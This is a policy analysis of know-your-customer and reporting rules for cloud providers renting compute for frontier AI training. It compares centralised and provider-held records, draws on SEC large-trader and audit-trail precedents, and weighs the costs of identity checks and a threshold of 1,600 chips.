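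A closer parallel to a leak of training plans is the 2016 intrusion into EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some companies had submitted test filings containing earnings they had not yet announced. Hackers stole these filings and passed them to traders. According to the SEC, the traders traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Advance news of a frontier run would stay valuable for months, rather than the few hours or days that the earnings figures did, and traders could use it to bet on chip makers and cloud companies as well as on the developer.

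In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept reports from chemical plants. Plants had to file when they held more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical, so these were a kind of threshold report. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned that they might have seen the plants' chemical surveys and security plans.

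From 2023 until early 2025, hackers also read the emails of about 100 officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The emails included sensitive details of banks' financial condition. Some large banks reportedly responded by sending the agency less information electronically. A similar breach could expose information from compute reports even if the database holding them were well protected, because officials would presumably discuss the reports by email.

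The harm from a breach depends on what the government has collected. If someone steals the hypothetical provider's three threshold reports, three developers suffer, perhaps badly. Their rivals learn about their next products, and thieves learn where to look for the weights. But the developers have the resources to respond, by moving a launch or tightening security, and most of the information is out of date within a year.

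If someone steals all 200,000 customer files, far more people are harmed, though most of them less seriously. A criminal could use the contact and payment details to write convincing messages that appear to come from the provider, and a hostile government could search the files for anonymous publishers and activists. A company can't change its owners as easily as its launch date, so ownership details stay useful to a thief for longer. If the files include usage logs, the thief also gets much of what was in the three threshold reports.

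A national database would also be a bigger target. If only 25 providers of this size sent in their files, it would hold five million, while the whole country might produce a few dozen reports a year on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Officials could store those reports on a computer with no internet connection and let ten people read them. They could hardly do the same with a database that investigators across the country wanted to search. If the files stay with the providers, a breach at one company exposes only that company's customers.

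### When the cloud provider is a rival

Leaving records with cloud providers protects customers from a breach at a government agency, but the providers may compete with those customers. Ramzanali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market, and that their parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the businesses that rent from them. He argues that because the parents sell so many other products, they have an incentive to watch what their cloud customers are doing. This affects more than AI developers, since an online shop may rent its servers from Amazon while competing with it for sales.

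A cloud provider already knows much of what a customer's rivals would want to know. Google develops its own models and also rents computing to Anthropic, so it almost certainly knows how many chips Anthropic uses and when. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get.

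A reporting duty could make this worse by requiring the provider to ask for more. The January 2024 draft would have required customers to disclose when their training runs would finish, how they protected their weights and what security breaches they had suffered. Few companies would willingly tell a competitor these things. A customer that had to answer might choose a provider without an AI lab, or give answers too vague to be useful to officials. If providers shared information to catch training runs split between them, as Egan and Heim suggest, several competitors would learn the same facts.

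Heim and colleagues expect reporting and record-keeping duties to have a limited effect on competition, because they would apply only to providers with very large AI clusters and to customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. This limits the number of companies affected, but they are the ones whose plans rivals most want to know.

Lawmakers could largely avoid the problem by splitting the report between the provider and the developer. The provider would send the government only what its own meters and customer files show, such as the customer's name and a range for its total compute. The developer would send everything else directly to the government. The law could also bar the provider from using the information for any other purpose and require it to keep the staff who handle reports apart from its AI lab. Auditors would have to check that separation, because customers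 could rarely prove a breach. Ramzanali would go further by having Congress require structural separation, which would keep cloud companies out of some businesses that compete with their customers. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would mean breaking up some of the largest companies in the world, which is a lot to ask for a reporting rule.

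## Can identity checks be limited to the largest customers?

Identity checks can mostly be limited to the largest customers if the aim is to learn who trains frontier models. Few customers rent enough chips to train one, and they usually negotiate with a sales team first, so a provider can check them before the work starts. Checking only these customers doesn't help investigators trace hackers, whose accounts are small. Providers also need to keep modest records on everyone else, because otherwise they can't tell when several ordinary accounts belong to one large customer.

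### Egan and Heim's proposal

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed requiring identity checks only for customers whose computing use would reach a threshold, set at the amount used for the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Before a customer reached it, the provider would identify the company and its owners, check their details against government registries, and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer would sublet any of it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile and keep a record of everyone it served or refused above the threshold.

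Limiting checks to the largest customers was attractive mainly because it would cost less. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, much of it on ordinary customers. The scheme they proposed would have affected a handful of cloud companies and a few of those companies' customers.

They also suggested a compromise, because Trump's Executive Order 13984 already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers of every size. Providers could make light checks on everyone and fully investigate only customers above the threshold.

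The US government adopted neither version. The Department of Commerce's January 2024 draft required full identity checks on foreign customers of every size. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest to Egan and Heim's idea. In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that know-your-customer rules would be part of a replacement for a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, according to a news report that Ramzanali cites. The export rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centers to check who owns their customers, but only to find companies with Chinese or other restricted parents.

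### An exemption for providers that watch for abuse

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) offered providers another way to avoid checking every foreign customer. A provider could ask to be excused from the customer identification program (CIP) if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the draft's term for rented computing.

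Under such a program, the provider lists signs of suspicious behavior, watches for them, responds when they appear and updates the list as hackers change their methods. Suppose a new customer pays with a card from one country, logs in from another, and within an hour starts probing thousands of outside computers for weaknesses. The provider might suspend the account regardless of the name on it.

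Before granting an exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would have consulted the government's defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Voluntary cooperation with law enforcement and membership in an industry consortium for detecting abuse would each have counted in a provider's favor. The provider would have had to report to Commerce every year, and Commerce could have revoked the exemption at any time.

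Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, argue that this exemption is better than the rule it would replace. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, after a year of meetings with a working group made up mainly of cloud companies. They object to CIPs mainly because most of the checking happens when an account opens. A hacker can invent an American identity, or pay an American to open the account, and then face less scrutiny than an honest customer in Germany.

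Kelly and Saade found that cloud companies already vary their checks according to risk. The companies compare a new customer's internet address, location, email domain and payment details. If these don't match, a company may ask the customer to turn off software that hides its location or, at some companies, to show identification to a camera. Companies rarely hire an outside firm to verify a customer's identity fully.

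Kelly and Saade would make abuse detection the normal requirement and CIPs the fallback. They also recommend that Commerce publish minimum standards for an acceptable program, pause the deadline for building a CIP while a provider tries to meet those standards, and let providers fix problems before losing an exemption. Without these changes, they expect providers to build a CIP simply because it carries less legal risk.

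The proposed consortium would train a shared system to recognize abuse without pooling customers' data. Each company would train a copy on its own records and send back only the changes to the system's internal numbers. The proposal advises against making government agencies permanent members, partly because the public might mistake the consortium for a surveillance program.

The argument is plausible, but Kelly and Saade have no data comparing how much abuse each approach prevents. Microsoft, which would have had to comply with the rule, paid for part of the study. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, doubted in 2024 that the exemption would save its members any work. One of the draft's warning signs was suspicious identity information, which a provider can notice only if it collects such information. The group also complained that the draft didn't explain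 how to apply or how long a decision would take.

The exemption didn't cover the reports on large training runs, which had to identify the customer. An exempt provider could have skipped the standard file on a foreigner with a small website, but would still have needed one on a foreign developer that trained a very large model. That is close to what Egan and Heim wanted, at least for foreign customers. However, an abuse program would do little to help the provider find that developer, since a company that pays its bills and trains a model for four months shows none of the usual signs of a hacker.

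### How securities regulators tried both designs

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used both approaches to track trading in shares and options. Its large trader rule applies only to people and firms that trade in very large amounts, while its Consolidated Audit Trail records everyone's orders.

Congress authorized the large trader system in 1990, after the stock market crash of 1987, but the SEC did not adopt the rule until 2011. A person becomes a large trader by trading at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month. The trader must then register with the SEC, generally within ten days, and give the identification number it receives to each of its brokers. The brokers attach the number to the trader's accounts, keep records of the trades, and send them to the SEC on request. The records must be ready by the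 morning after a trade.

The trader has to add up its trading across all its brokers and the companies it controls. A firm that trades $8 million a day through each of three brokers must register, even though no single broker handles $20 million. Brokers also have to watch for customers who seem large enough to register but haven't. A trader that expects to cross the threshold can register early, and one that stays below it for a full calendar year can ask for inactive status.

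The Consolidated Audit Trail grew out of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators needed months to reconstruct the crash from separate sets of records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build one database of every order, from the time a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers generally report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. A separate part of the system links the orders to customers.

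| | Large trader rule | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Traders above a daily or monthly threshold | Everyone who places an order |
| Who holds the trading records? | Each broker | A central database run for the exchanges and the brokers' regulator |
| How does the SEC see them? | By asking a broker | By searching |
| Who links accounts at different brokers? | The trader, by using one number | The database, by using a code for each customer |

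Critics objected that the audit trail collects data on millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, and that a single theft of that data could expose their investments. In April 2024, two investors and a conservative policy group sued the SEC in Texas, arguing among other things that the collection violated the Fourth Amendment.

The SEC has gradually removed personal details from the database. In 2020 it let brokers leave out Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for individuals who have a Social Security or taxpayer number. Each of them still has a code in the database derived from that number, so an investigator can follow one person's trades across several brokers. To learn the person's name, the investigator has to ask a broker.

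The system's cost led to a separate dispute. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's plan for dividing the cost, partly because it let exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. The court didn't decide whether the audit trail itself was legal. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins ordered a broad review of the system that year.

A cloud law could use an identification number like the one assigned to large traders. A company planning to use a great deal of computing would register with the Commerce Department and give its number to every provider it rented from. Providers would attach the number to the company's usage records and refuse very large orders from anyone without one. Officials could then ask each provider for the usage recorded under that number and add up the totals, without making competing providers exchange customer lists.

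The SEC's change to the audit trail also shows how a government can hold activity records while companies keep the names. This arrangement would protect ordinary cloud customers better than it would protect frontier developers, who are so few that their usage alone could identify them.

The large trader rule doesn't show that identity checks can be limited to customers above the threshold, though, because American brokers have had to identify everyone who opens an account since 2003. The rule adds an identification number and a duty to register to those existing records. Banks' cash reports also depend on other customer records. Cloud companies have billing details on most customers but no general duty to verify them.

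### Who wants what?

Commerce received 522 submissions on its January 2024 draft rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Most of the organizations discussed here wanted to keep foreign hackers off American machines, but they disagreed about whether identifying customers would help.

Large cloud companies mainly wanted to collect less data. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Yet Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks on powerful AI in 2023. The two positions are consistent if the checks apply only to big AI customers. Friedman also reports, in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for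 IaaS Providers*, that Amazon Web Services raised security concerns about the draft.

BSA, which represents software companies, asked Commerce to require training reports only above a defined amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also recommends a compute threshold, which Commerce could adjust. It supports customer identification programs (CIPs) too, provided that Commerce works with providers to make them effective and affordable. A clear threshold is one of the few points on which BSA and the CSET researchers agreed, although BSA wanted it mainly to narrow the rule.

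Small and medium-sized hosting firms, which make up most of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, wanted Commerce to withdraw the draft. The coalition argued that providers can't see what customers run and should be able to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it is training a covered model. Relying on such statements would be cheap, but a developer with something to hide could lie. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further and asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984, calling know-your-customer rules costly and ineffective.

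The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, argued that the training reports would force many providers to break the Stored Communications Act, and asked Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to companies the act doesn't cover. It thought the record-keeping rules were lawful under that act but too intrusive. It wanted providers to keep less information for less time, and to destroy a person's documents as soon as they had confirmed that the person was American.

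The same group pointed out that a driver's license can't prove that someone is a US person under the draft, because foreigners can get one too. A provider that relied on documents might have to ask a journalist in Ohio for a passport before renting them a small server. Checks that began at a compute threshold would avoid this problem for nearly everyone. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also presents identity checks as a threat to free speech online.

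Some AI policy researchers have focused on developers instead. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) commented on the quarterly notices that Commerce proposed in September 2024. IAPS wanted Commerce to request extra reports after sudden breakthroughs and to let employees and outsiders report concerns voluntarily. An employee might reveal a large run that neither the developer nor its cloud provider had reported.

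Security officials have been the strongest supporters of broad checks. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which Kelly and Saade quote, said that carrying out Trump's order would make it harder for adversaries to abuse American infrastructure. But a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded in September 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. It wanted the government to develop best practices before considering such checks.

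### What would identity checks cost?

In the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that its draft rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. Commerce didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837, and it assumed that each would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking.

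| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $39 per customer | Commerce | 20 minutes of a manager's time to collect and verify details |
| $270,672 to $171.7 million a year | Commerce | All affected American companies |
| At least $1 million or so, and a year of engineering | A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Building a CIP at one smaller company |
| $500 to $4,500 per review | A 2022 survey of global banks, cited by the coalition | A bank's know-your-customer review |

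Commerce's highest cost estimate averages about $93,500 a year per company. The coalition thought Commerce's count of companies was also too low, because the official industry category that best matches cloud and hosting firms has more than 17,000 members. If all of them had to comply at that average cost, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year. That is probably too high, since many may not sell the kind of service the draft covered.

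The coalition's estimates come from opponents of the rule, and its comparison with banks is only partly fair. A bank's review of a client can take months, while a hosting company might check the card and passport of someone renting a $5 server in minutes. But the bank figures may be a good guide to what it costs to investigate a large AI customer with owners in several countries. If the hypothetical provider with 200,000 customers fully reviewed only the forty largest, at $4,500 each, it would spend $180,000, compared with $7.8 million for checking everyone at Commerce's rate. In this example, a compute threshold would save about $7.6 million, even though each check would cost over a hundred times more.

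### A threshold of 1,600 chips

Suppose a law requires a full identity check on any customer that wants to hold more than 1,600 H100s at once, or the same capacity in other chips. Below that threshold, a customer can't reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. The law would work well only if providers could recognize such customers in time, deal with those just below the threshold, and recover earlier records when someone crosses it. It should also place little burden on small companies.

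Providers should usually know in advance which customers will become large. Renting 1,600 H100s costs about $2.1 million a month at $1.80 per chip-hour, and Egan and Heim expect frontier-scale buyers to negotiate with salespeople and reserve scarce chips early. Gradual growth also leaves time for a check. A customer that starts with 500 chips and adds 20 percent each month will ask for more than 1,600 in its eighth month. By then it will have used about 4.7 million chip-hours, or 7 percent of what it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The provider can finish the check before handing over the extra chips, so warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the compute threshold are only a backup.

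Limiting identity checks to the largest customers works less well if lawmakers care about smaller runs. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the equivalent line would be 160 chips, which cost about $210,000 a month. Spending at that level is much more common among ordinary businesses, and some may order online without talking to anyone.

Customers just below the line are harder to deal with. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for a year can perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the European threshold, without a full check. A larger developer might set up ten subsidiaries and have each rent 1,500. Together their 15,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. If the subsidiaries shared one training run, their machines would need a fast network between them, and the provider would probably notice when setting it up. The developer might avoid notice by having them rent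 from different providers and training the model in stages.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers could look for such customers using private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. But matching names won't connect subsidiaries with different names unless the lists include their owners. A better approach, used in the large trader rule, is to make the parent company add up its own use and register. A dishonest parent could still fail to register, so providers would need at least a legal name and a verified means of payment for smaller customers who rent AI chips. These light checks could reasonably start at a few dozen chips and leave out customers who only host a website. The drug company with 64 chips would go through these checks, but not the full investigation that the 2024 draft required for foreign customers.

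When a customer crosses the line, its earlier usage matters too. The company with 1,500 chips might ask for 5,000 more after a year, having already done almost a fifth of the computing needed to reach 10^26 FLOP. The provider can usually recover that total from its bills. But it won't know who owned the company a year ago or which internet addresses the company used, unless it kept those details for some other reason. The missing details matter little for estimating the size of a run, but they could matter a lot if investigators later suspect that a front company did the early work. The law could require providers to preserve whatever records they have as soon as a customer asks to cross the line, but any details they hadn't recorded by then would still be missing.

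Small providers would have little compliance work. One that owns fewer than 1,600 H100s can't supply a customer above the line by itself, so it could send Commerce a one-page statement of its capacity instead of spending $1 million on a CIP. It would need light checks only if it rented out AI chips. Commerce refused to exempt small companies from its 2024 draft because hackers could use them to attack others. That reason makes sense for a rule against hacking, but it is much weaker for a rule about frontier training, which a small company's machines can't support.

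Resellers need separate treatment because they may own no chips. A reseller might rent 5,000 H100s from a large cloud company and pass 2,000 of them to one developer. The cloud company can see the machines but may know only the reseller's name. The reseller knows who the developer is but, as Kelly and Saade point out, typically can't see what its customers do. The law would have to make the reseller identify any customer above the line and give the cloud company that customer's name or a registration number. Many resellers would prefer to give the number because they guard their customer lists. A small reseller could use the cloud company's system to run the checks, as the 2024 draft would have allowed.
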